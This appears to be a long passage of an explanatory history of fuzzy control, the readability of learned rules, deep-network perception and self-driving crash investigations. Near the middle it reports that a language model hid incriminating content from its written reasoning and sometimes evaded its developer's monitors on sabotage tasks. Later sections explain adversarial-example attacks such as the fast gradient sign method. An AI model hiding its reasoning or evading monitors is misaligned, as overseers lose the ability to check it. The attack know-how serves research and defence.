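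Control engineers complained, more practically, that fuzzy controllers were not as good as the alternatives. In December 1998 Michael Athans, a control theorist who had spent most of his career at MIT, debated Zadeh at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in Tampa, Florida. Athans argued that conventional control gives better results than fuzzy control on well-known control problems, that fuzzy rules copy the habits of fallible human operators, and that a designer without a model of the plant can't prove that the loop is stable. Zadeh defended fuzzy logic for tasks that people do well but that are hard to describe with equations. The two met again in Aachen in 1999, where Athans gave a talk called "Crisp Control Is Always Better Than Fuzzy Feedback Control".

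Athans was almost certain to win a comparison on a textbook problem. If the equations of the plant are exact and the goal is to minimise a stated cost function, an optimal controller achieves the lowest possible value by definition, and a fuzzy controller can at best equal it. These conditions are harder to meet on real plants, and on the steam engine the fuzzy rules often outperformed a PID controller. But a PID controller with fixed gains is a weak benchmark, and even Bernard preferred analytic controllers to his own rules for the reactor's main control task.

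"Always better" can't be true of the finished controllers, because a fuzzy system with enough rules can approximate any continuous control function, including the one Athans would have designed. The choice is between a design method that requires a model of the plant, which may be expensive or impossible to get, and one that requires somebody who already controls the plant well.

The person who supplied the rules may be wrong, as Athans said, and the rules for the Norwich sewage works had an obvious omission. But an operator can also know things that a simple controller misses, as the lime-kiln operators did, and engineers can tune the rules until they do better than the person who supplied them. The objection also applies outside fuzzy control. ALVINN copied a human driver too, and because it had no rules to inspect, a bad habit would have been harder to find.

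Athans's strongest argument is about stability, because rules that are stable at one speed can be unstable at another, as in the lane-keeping example. Mamdani's 1976 answer, that models are never exact, is a reason to leave a margin for error but hardly a reason to skip the proof. Elkan had described heuristic control, which includes fuzzy control, as giving up guarantees in return for more realism and better performance in typical conditions. That may be a good choice for a washing machine, but it is a poor one where a rare failure can kill somebody. Researchers began developing stability proofs for fuzzy loops before the debate. These show that fuzzy controllers can be proved stable, but they also confirm that a proof needs a model, since the standard ones start from a model of the plant.

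Zadeh's best argument was that many everyday tasks tolerate imprecision. In his 1994 reply to Elkan, he listed parking a car, filling a tub with hot water, crossing a traffic intersection and riding a bicycle as things people do by approximate rules. A few rough rules are enough for parking because many final positions are acceptable, so a precise model would solve a harder problem than the driver has.

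Most cyclists begin a right turn by steering slightly to the left, which makes the bicycle lean to the right, but few of them know that they do this. If asked for a rule, they would probably say "to go right, turn the handlebars right", and a controller that followed this rule would make the bicycle fall over.

Zadeh said that some problems suit only fuzzy logic and others suit only neural networks. Taken literally, "only" is too strong, since both methods can approximate the same functions. His claim makes more sense as a statement about where the knowledge comes from. Rules are a quick way to use what a person can state in terms of a few measured quantities, while a skill that a person can only demonstrate, such as steering from road images in ALVINN's case, calls for training. Many machines need both. For example, a car that keeps its lane can use a trained network to find the lines and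 a short list of rules to steer.

### Elkan's prediction about larger systems

Elkan predicted that as designers gave fuzzy systems more rules, more inputs and chains of reasoning, the systems would run into the problems that had already slowed conventional expert systems. Large rule bases are hard to maintain, a condition missing from one rule can lead to a wrong conclusion, and long chains of reasoning can produce contradictions.

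Vadiee and Jamshidi argued that fuzzy systems were not brittle in this way, because neighbouring rules fill small gaps by interpolation. Interpolation works if a rule is missing between two sensible neighbours, but it did not work at Norwich, where none of the rules depended on whether the sludge concentration was already recovering.

The credit assignment problem also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With overlapping triangular sets, a reading usually belongs to two neighbouring sets, so at most four rules fire at once in a full table for two inputs. An engineer who sees a bad command then has at most four conclusions to examine. With nine inputs, as at Norwich, up to 2⁹ = 512 rules can fire at once, and each may contribute only a little to the result. If rules also feed other rules, the fault may be several steps back.

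Backpropagation avoids part of this problem, because it can calculate each rule's contribution to an error as easily for hundreds of rules as for hundreds of network weights. But it adjusts the rules to reduce the error without preserving the meaning of their terms, so "high" may no longer describe values a person would call high. Since 2000, researchers have tested how many rules a person can still follow and whether rules stay readable after a program has tuned them.

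## From 2000: whether rules stay readable when they are learned or numerous

### How quickly the rules multiply

Almost all the working fuzzy controllers that Elkan examined had fewer than 100 rules. A designer who wants a rule for every situation soon passes that number, because a complete table for n inputs with m fuzzy sets each has mⁿ rules. With five sets per input, the numbers are:

| Inputs | Complete table | Layers of two-input systems | One input per rule |
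|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 625 | 75 | 20 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 225 | 50 |

An engineer reading one rule every ten seconds, day and night, would need about three years to read the complete table for ten inputs. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, attributes this size to the flat structure of rule bases. Each rule covers one small box of the input space, and a flat list cannot take advantage of weak relationships between some inputs.

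### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to leave out most of the rules, as the designers of the Norwich sewage controller did. Hüllermeier gives a smaller example from the textile industry, where an expert used eight rules to describe how the colour yield of polyester depends on dye concentration, temperature and time. The terms in these rules allow 12 combinations (three temperatures, two times and two concentrations). Three of the 12 have no rule, including both combinations with a medium temperature and a low concentration.

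Two of the rules also conflict. At a medium temperature and a high concentration, one rule gives a high yield, but another gives a medium yield if the time is also short. A person would read the second as an exception to the first, but a fuzzy system applies both. If both fire fully, a weighted average puts the yield halfway between medium and high. A reader could easily miss both problems, even though the eight rules take less than a minute to read.

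Programs can also select which rules to leave out. *Selection of Rules by Orthogonal Transformations and Genetic Algorithms* (Rey, Galende and colleagues, 2013) takes this approach because fuzzy models built from data are often accurate but too complex to read easily. But a program that selects rules by their effect on the data may discard a rule for a rare emergency, because that rule hardly ever affects the result.

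In 1998 William Combs and James Andrews proposed giving each rule only one input, which cuts the ten-input table to 50 rules. Each input then contributes to the output independently of the others. This would be a disadvantage on a plant like the MIT reactor, where the right response to a power error also depends on the power level.

Layered systems, which G. V. S. Raju and colleagues introduced in 1991, keep some of these interactions. A small fuzzy system combines two inputs into an intermediate value, which becomes an input to the next small system. With n inputs, this takes (n − 1)·m² rules.

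The intermediate value replaces both of its inputs, so some information is lost. Suppose the first layer of a lane-keeping controller combines distance from the centre and heading into one value, "drift", and the second layer combines drift with speed. At one speed, a car one metre left of the centre and a centred car pointing six degrees to the left may need the same steering, so both get the same drift. At a higher speed, heading may matter more and the two cars would need different steering, but the second layer can't provide it because it receives the same drift for both.

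If a program chooses which inputs to combine, the result may be a quantity that no one has a word for, unlike "drift", which at least means something to a driver. A rule that begins "if value 7 is medium" is then no easier to read than a weight in a neural network.

Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, asked 25 people at a conference on fuzzy systems to rank three designs for identifying irises from four flower measurements. The flat design had 16 rules. The two layered designs had 12 each, but one was parallel, with two small systems feeding a third, and the other was a chain. The parallel design was ranked most interpretable by 76 per cent of participants and the chain by 8 per cent, possibly because a parallel design can pair the two sepal measurements and the two petal measurements, so that each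 intermediate value describes a part of the flower. In a larger version, the flat design had 81 rules and the chain 27, yet five people put the flat design first and four the chain. The number of rules was a poor guide to what these specialists found readable. The study recorded only their opinions and did not test whether they could predict what the systems would do.

Trees are another alternative. Genetic fuzzy trees link small rule bases in layers and tune them by simulated evolution. Fuzzy pattern trees, which Hüllermeier helped to develop, replace each small rule base with a single operation such as "and", "or" or an average. For example, a pattern tree might define "high colour yield" as "high concentration, and the average of high temperature and long time". If the degrees of high concentration, high temperature and long time are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the last two average 0.5. The "and"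 then takes the smaller of 0.8 and 0.5, so the degree of high colour yield is 0.5. The tree is compact, but the average of "high temperature" and "long time" is again a quantity without a name.

### How training can swap "low" and "medium"

Even a controller with two rules can become misleading if a program adjusts its fuzzy sets. Suppose a burner has settings from 0 to 10, and its controller has these rules:

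- If the pressure is low, set the burner to 2.
- If the pressure is medium, set the burner to 8.

The engineer has mixed up the two settings, since low pressure calls for more heat. "Low" and "medium" are Gaussians centred on 4 and 6 bar, each with a width of 4. The training data are two readings from an operator, who set the burner to 8 at 3 bar and to 2 at 7 bar.

Backpropagation holds the burner settings still and moves the fuzzy sets. At 3 bar the output is too weak, so training pulls "medium", whose rule sets the burner to 8, towards 3 bar and pushes "low" away. With a step size of 0.1, the two sets coincide after about four steps and have changed places after about thirty:

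| | Centre of "low" | Centre of "medium" | Burner at 3 bar (should be 8) | Burner at 7 bar (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 bar | 6 bar | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| After 4 steps | 5 bar | 5 bar | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After 30 steps | 8 bar | 2 bar | 6.9 | 3.1 |

The controller's errors have fallen at every stage, but it now classifies a pressure of 3 bar as "medium" to degree 0.94 and "low" to degree 0.21. An operator who reads the rule "if the pressure is low, set the burner to 2" will expect the opposite of what the burner does.

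ANFIS would also adjust the rules' conclusions. With the fuzzy sets in their original places, its least-squares step fits both readings exactly by setting the burner to 17.2 for "low" and −7.2 for "medium". The sets keep their order, but the burner can't be set to either value. Only the blend of the two gives a usable setting, so a person can't learn what the controller does by reading the rules one at a time.

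### Constraints and measures

Researchers have proposed constraints on training to keep the words meaningful, and Corrado Mencar and Anna Maria Fanelli collected them in a 2008 survey. Common ones are:

- Each fuzzy set reaches a degree of 1 somewhere.
- Every possible reading belongs to at least one set to a reasonable degree, such as 0.5.
- Neighbouring sets remain distinguishable.
- The sets stay in their natural order, so that "low" comes before "medium".
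- Each input has only a few sets, often at most seven or nine.

One way to check whether two sets are distinguishable is to divide the area they share by the total area they cover:

similarity of A and B = area of (A and B) / area of (A or B)

The result is 0 for sets that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. In the burner example it starts at 0.57, rises to 1 when the sets coincide, and falls to 0.17 after they have changed places. The sets would therefore break a limit on similarity while passing each other, but by this measure they would be better after the swap than before it. The order constraint prevents the swap. It would hold both sets near 5 bar and leave the burner at about 5 for both readings. This is poor control, but the large remaining error would prompt the engineer to check the rules and find the mistake.

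The strictest policy fixes the fuzzy sets in advance and lets the program choose only the rules. A less strict one, *HILK*, combines an expert's rules with rules learned from data. This requires care because the two kinds of rules can contradict or repeat each other.

*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, an overview by Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, divides measures of interpretability into two groups. One group measures complexity, for example by counting rules and conditions, and the other measures whether the words have kept their meanings. Detlef Nauck's 2003 index for classifiers mainly measures complexity, and exchanging the names "low" and "high" throughout the rules would not change its score. One of its three factors is the number of classes divided by the total number of conditions in the rules. For the flat iris systems, this factor is 3/64 (0.047) with 16 rules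 and 3/324 (0.009) with 81.

An index called GM3M measures how well fuzzy sets keep their meaning during training by comparing the trained sets with the originals. It is the cube root of the product of three scores, for how little the sets have moved, how well they have kept their proportions and how much their areas still match the originals. It would expose the swapped burner sets if the original ones were sensible. Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) generalised the index in *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs*, but pointed out that no single measure covers everything people mean by interpretability.

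Both groups of measures can neglect how rules work together. *Fingrams* distinguishes the readability of the rule base from the comprehensibility of the whole system, which includes the procedure that combines the rules. It addresses the neglect by drawing the rule base as a network, with lines between rules that fire together. Such a line would join the two conflicting dyeing rules.

These measures need to be checked against the judgments of human readers. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built a tool called FuzzIC that computes several of them, and ran a user study to see which ones mattered. Some criteria captured features that made rule bases considerably easier to interpret in practice, while others mattered less than expected. They also state that using fuzzy sets does not by itself guarantee interpretability.

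### Hüllermeier's critique and the replies

Hüllermeier made that point more sharply in 2017, under the heading "The myth of interpretability". He accepted that small models written by an expert are understandable, especially to the expert. But he argued that fuzzy models built from data are "not at all more interpretable than any other type of model" and are often less so.

One of his reasons was that an accurate model usually needs many rules, which may carry weights and interact in complicated ways. He added that decision trees have the same problem, since accurate ones often have hundreds of nodes. Another reason was that training places the fuzzy sets where they reduce the error. Their positions depend on a random sample of data, and a few outliers can shift them, so there may be no suitable word for a set, let alone one that different users would understand in the same way. A program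 that shows users the exact curves instead of words may overload them with technical detail.

He also pointed out that the person's role has changed from writing the rules to receiving them. The sinter-plant and sewage engineers could remember why they had written their rules, but someone who receives a trained rule base has no such memory.

Fuzzy researchers had conceded part of this before he wrote, as Rey and colleagues' remark about complexity shows. Their best reply is the constraints on training, which answer the argument about meaning because they prevent a program from moving "low" and so changing what the word means. The constraints help less with the number of rules. A complete table for ten inputs would satisfy every constraint on the list and still have 9,765,625 rules, and the methods for reducing that number bring back gaps or unnamed intermediate values.

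Hüllermeier also complained that researchers assumed, without good scientific support, that rules are readable. His own claim that learned rules are no more readable than other models had the same weakness, because he argued for it without testing it on readers.

### Learning a controller that people can read

Some researchers have tried to learn fuzzy controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2016), Daniel Hein and colleagues first used data to build a simulation of the system to be controlled. They then tuned the rules with a particle swarm, a method that repeatedly adjusts many candidate settings, moving each towards the best values it has reached so far and the best that others have reached.

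Particle swarm optimization tunes a fixed set of rules whose inputs someone must choose beforehand. If every rule has a condition for every available sensor, the rules become too long to read. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (2018) therefore builds the rules by genetic programming, which combines and alters small expressions over many generations and selects the inputs in the process. Hein and colleagues compared the two methods on an industrial benchmark and on the cart-pole swing-up, in which a cart moves back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright.

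*Comparison of fuzzy rule-based policy creation algorithms* compares three published learning methods on toy control problems, judging the controllers on both performance and interpretability. The motive is certification, since critical systems need a decision model that an authority can validate, and neural networks, though they perform best, are hard to explain. Toy problems are a reasonable place to start, but they rarely test how well a method handles many inputs. The cart-pole, for example, has only four measurements: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole.

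### Experiments on readers

The usual experiment is forward simulation, in which people see an input, predict what the system will decide, and are scored on accuracy. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) explains that the test works only if participants can't succeed through general knowledge or visual intuition. The study also checks whether people who predict well can state the rule, since these are different abilities.

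In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people on two neural networks, which classified mushrooms and wines from six measurements each. Some participants saw a small decision tree that approximated the network, others saw a list of weights to multiply by the measurements before adding up the results, and a third group saw a mixture of both. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

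People predicted the network's decisions better when they could read the rules. For mushrooms, they were right 78.7 per cent of the time with the tree in view and 63.9 per cent from memory, where guessing would give 50. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. The tree agreed with the network in 90 per cent of cases, so following it perfectly would have given a score of 90. If people's mistakes were spread evenly, those with the tree in view departed from it in about one case in seven for mushrooms and one in five for wine. These were the more capable readers, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check.

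Weights sometimes worked better than rules. With the explanation in view, the mushroom tree was clearly better than the weights, which gave 65.6 per cent. But when people had to predict the wine network from memory, those who had learned the weights scored 72.3 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent for the tree. People seem to find it easier to remember that alcohol counts strongly in favour than to remember a chain of thresholds. This matters for an operator who learns a machine's rules in training and later has to act without the manual.

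Earlier studies also disagree about whether rules or weights help more, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that this depends on the task and the data. They found no significant difference between trees two and three levels deep, but a three-level tree has at most eight end points. Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested larger models in 2011, comparing decision tables, trees and lists of rules, and found that people answered more slowly and less accurately as the models grew. Tables gave the best results, which fits the experience with the one-page tables of early fuzzy control. Isaac Lage and colleagues reported in 2019 that introducing new intermediate concepts slowed readers more than repeating familiar variables did, which counts against layered systems. No study has established how many rules a model can have before people stop understanding it.

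All these figures probably make fuzzy rules look more readable than they are. In an ordinary decision tree, each case follows one path to one answer. In a fuzzy controller, several rules usually fire together, and the reader has to estimate a weighted average. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while doing similar arithmetic. Many ignored the smaller terms or made rough estimates, and one found it hard to decide when the total was close to the dividing line.

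People who can predict a system's output may still miss its errors. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people a simple model that estimated apartment prices. Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its estimates when it had only two inputs. But people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing when it badly misjudged an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. The model used weights and not rules, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that operators won't necessarily catch more errors just because they can see how a controller works.

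*ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its next move, then rate how much they trusted it. Each person did four trials. Such a test can show whether people can follow a tree in front of them, but four trials are far too few to show whether they would spot a rare bad move, and a high trust rating is not evidence that they would.

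### Fired rules and explanations added later

In the mushroom and wine experiment, the networks made the decisions, and each tree was a separate model made afterwards to explain its network by imitating it. By contrast, a fuzzy controller calculates its output directly from its rules. In the steam-engine example, four rules fired and their weighted average was −3.71. To find how much the rule for "high and steady" contributed, an engineer can delete it and recalculate, which gives −2.75, exactly the output the controller would have produced without that rule.

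Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to change one measurement so that the network would change its decision. For wine, people given a tree that imitated the network succeeded in 26.8 per cent of trials, against 43.6 per cent for people given the weights. This seems to be partly because readers of the tree made changes just large enough to cross one of its thresholds, while the network's dividing line lay elsewhere. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using rules to imitate a network than against using rules to compute the decision.

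A fired rule can still mislead if its words are wrong. In the trained burner controller, the rule for "medium" pressure fires more strongly than any other at 3 bar. A log of firing strengths would record the calculation accurately, but the word "medium" would give the operator a false idea of the pressure. The words only describe the fuzzy sets that the controller computes with, so somebody has to keep them accurate.

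Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text affects the words that follow, but it is only part of the computation, whereas a fuzzy controller's rules are all of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

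## From 2012: deep networks take over perception

### Features without names

Every fuzzy system described so far starts from quantities that somebody has already named, such as steam pressure, dye concentration or petal length. Training can shift the boundaries of "high", but it can't add a new quantity. A camera delivers only brightness values. A convolutional network, the kind of neural network that took over image recognition after 2012, learns during training to extract useful quantities from those values, such as the edge of a lane or the outline of a cyclist.

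The network's basic part is a kernel, a small grid of weights that the program slides across the image, computing a weighted sum at each position. The stripe detector with weights of −1, 2 and −1 is a kernel for a single row of pixels. If the row reads 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, the kernel gives −0.8, 1.6 and −0.8 at its three positions. Most modern networks then replace negative sums with zero. The result, 0, 1.6 and 0, maps where the stripe is. Because the same weights apply everywhere, a stripe at the top left gets the same response as one at the bottom right. A hundred kernels of 3 by 3 weights need 900 weights for an image of any size, whereas a hundred ordinary units connected to every pixel of a 200 by 100 image need two million.

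A pooling step often follows. It keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so a slight shift of the stripe matters less. The next layer slides its own kernels over the first layer's maps and can respond to combinations, such as two stripes that meet at a corner. Later layers respond to combinations of these patterns. Backpropagation sets all the kernels, adding up the corrections to each weight from every position in the image. The stripe detectors are not designed by hand, but they tend to appear in the first layer because they reduce the error.

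In *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026) call convolutional networks inherently uninterpretable because the learned kernels are abstract. Researchers can draw pictures of what some units respond to, as Pomerleau did for ALVINN, but many units in a large network respond to mixtures of features that have no everyday name.

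### The ImageNet contest

Kunihiko Fukushima proposed a forerunner of convolutional networks in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. A contest in 2012 changed opinion of these networks. It used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs learned from about 1.2 million pictures and then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. A network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed the right category in 15.3 per cent of pictures. The next best entry, which relied on features designed by hand, missed it in 26.2 per cent. The winning network had 60 million weights, about 15,000 times as many as ALVINN, and ran on two graphics processors made for video games.

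By 2015 the best network had an error rate below 4 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a person who had practised the task. This comparison somewhat overstated the networks' ability. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs using the original procedure, and existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them.

Since about 2020, transformers, a design first used for text, have matched or overtaken convolutional networks on many vision tasks, and general-purpose AI models now accept pictures as well as words. Trained vision systems also guide driverless taxis. Their failures increasingly involve unusual scenes, such as a flooded road or a motorway lane closed for repairs, more than ordinary cars and pedestrians.

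### Many small changes that add up

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the networks made these errors because they were too linear, whereas many researchers had first blamed their complicated, nonlinear behaviour.

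A single unit might be connected to 20,000 pixels, with weights of either 0.05 or −0.05. If its weighted sum for a certain image is −5, the sigmoid gives 0.007, a confident "no". An attacker then brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every other pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Each change raises the sum by only 0.0005, but together they raise it by 20,000 × 0.0005 = 10. The sum is now 5 and the output 0.993, a confident "yes". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.07, which explains why ordinary camera noise does so little harm.

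*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) gives the general form. If the attacker adds a change η to the input x, the weighted sum becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

and with η = ε · sign(w), where ε is the largest change allowed per pixel, the added term is ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. It grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε.

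In a network with many layers, a pixel affects the answer through many weights. Backpropagation can calculate their combined effect, which is how much the error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. It works well because designers favour almost linear units, which make networks easier to train. With an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow's group got one network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the same method produced error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet.

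The best-known defence is to include adversarial examples in the training. It helps, but in 2024 even the strongest networks trained this way still failed on about a quarter of small photographs when attackers could change each pixel by 8 levels out of 255. (For some networks, verification programs can prove that no change within a stated limit alters the answer.)

A fuzzy controller that reads two gauges is much less exposed to this kind of attack, because two tiny changes can't add up to much unless the controller's output changes extremely sharply with its inputs. This protection comes from having few inputs, so a neural network with the same two inputs has it too. If the readings come from a camera, though, an attacker can alter the image so that the rules receive the wrong position for the car.

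### Fuzzy classifiers under attack

Fuzzy rules can still take over the last step of image recognition. Shankar and colleagues removed the final layers of three convolutional networks, which turn features into a category, and put a trained fuzzy system with 20 rules in their place. They attacked the original and fuzzy versions with projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step many times and keeps the total change within ε. The test sets were handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each network still classified correctly, first for the plain version and then for the fuzzy one:

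| Test set and ε | ConvNet | VGG | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.7 / 96.9 | 98.2 / 97.9 | 84.1 / 87.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 34.4 / 40.6 | 25.9 / 25.4 | 25.4 / 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.6 / 19.4 | 20.0 / 19.9 | 26.6 / 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 6.9 / 6.1 | 5.3 / 6.1 | 7.9 / 7.0 |

The fuzzy version did better in five of the twelve comparisons and worse in seven, mostly by small margins. Shankar and colleagues conclude that fuzzy rules can help some designs, notably ResNet18, but not all. A second attack, which alters random squares and needs no gradients, gave a similar pattern.

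Even this modest conclusion may be too favourable, because the attack looks weak and a stronger one might erase or reverse the differences. On handwritten digits the plain networks kept 84 to 98 per cent of their answers at an ε of 0.3, although Goodfellow's single-step attack had fooled a plain network on nine digits out of ten at 0.25. One possible reason is that each step moved a pixel by only 1/35 of ε, so an attack that started from the original image and took fewer than 35 steps could not change any pixel by the full ε.

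The 20 rules at the end also seem unlikely to give much protection, since the altered pixels have already passed through the convolutional layers by then. The rules don't make the classifier readable either. ResNet18 supplies 512 features, and if every rule has a condition for each, the rule base has 10,240 conditions on unnamed quantities.

Le (2019), in *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic*, changed the networks more thoroughly and reported better resistance to attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and better rejection of meaningless noise. Le also found behaviour that the linear argument could not explain. But a defence may only make harmful changes harder to calculate. For example, the curve of a Gaussian fuzzy set is almost flat far from its centre, so an attacker learns little from the gradient even where a harmful change exists. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David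 Wagner showed that several published defences had worked mainly by hiding useful gradients in this way, and broke most of them with attacks designed for the purpose. Shankar and colleagues leave attacks aimed at the fuzzy part to future work. So the evidence that fuzzy classifiers resist attack better is thin, and it comes from two preprints that used small images.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The car's classifier used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was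 presumably a trained classifier, as was usual by then.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
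| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman from over 100 metres away in the dark. The perception program then failed to classify her correctly and kept changing its answer. This perception error is difficult to trace to any particular network weight.

Engineers had written the logic that received these labels, and it made the error much worse. Whenever the label changed, the program discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It also treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, and its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Extrapolating from her successive positions, whatever the label, would probably have shown that she was crossing.

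That would have mattered because, by a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits, and it was 48 metres from the point of impact when the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the crash.

When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this rule because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres. A further rule allowed full automatic braking only when it could still prevent a crash, not when it could merely soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it struck her. Braking at the permitted maximum from the moment of the prediction would have slowed it to perhaps 20 mph if the brakes had acted instantly. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, however, and under that limit the car would have slowed only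 to about 35 mph.

Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, an independent check on the main controller much like a run-time monitor. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. (Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.)

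The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The crash also complicates the case for readable rules, because it shows that a dangerous rule can seem reasonable to someone reading it. "Discard the history when the label changes" sounds sensible, since a bicycle and a car move differently. The rule became deadly only when combined with a classifier that kept changing the object's label. But once investigators had the log, the faulty rules were easy to identify, and Uber changed them. The omission in the Norwich sewage rules had been found in much the same way.

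### Crash rates of driverless taxis

One crash says little about how often such cars injure people. The largest body of evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and compared eleven types of crash with police-reported crashes of human drivers. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

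| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate. The figures count crashes regardless of fault. The advantage was largest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes instead of 404, and much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169.

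The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo weighted the human figures towards the areas where its taxis drive most, but could not adjust for the time of day. The human injury rate also includes an upward correction for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction to about 74 per cent, which is still large. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction.

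Other limits are harder to correct for. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles are too few for firm conclusions about deaths. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports and published the data so others could repeat the work. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. That analysis also found a falling crash rate per mile, although the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

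These are good results for a system that depends on trained perception, but they describe the whole system, including its lidar, detailed maps, written safeguards and remote staff, so they do not show how much the networks contributed.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

A fleet can have a low average crash rate even if every car has the same specific fault. In autumn 2025 Waymo's taxis began to drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this behaviour until a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was blocking the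 bus, and the taxi drove on. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy had worked, since most of the violations had occurred after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases, in which a taxi in Austin stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

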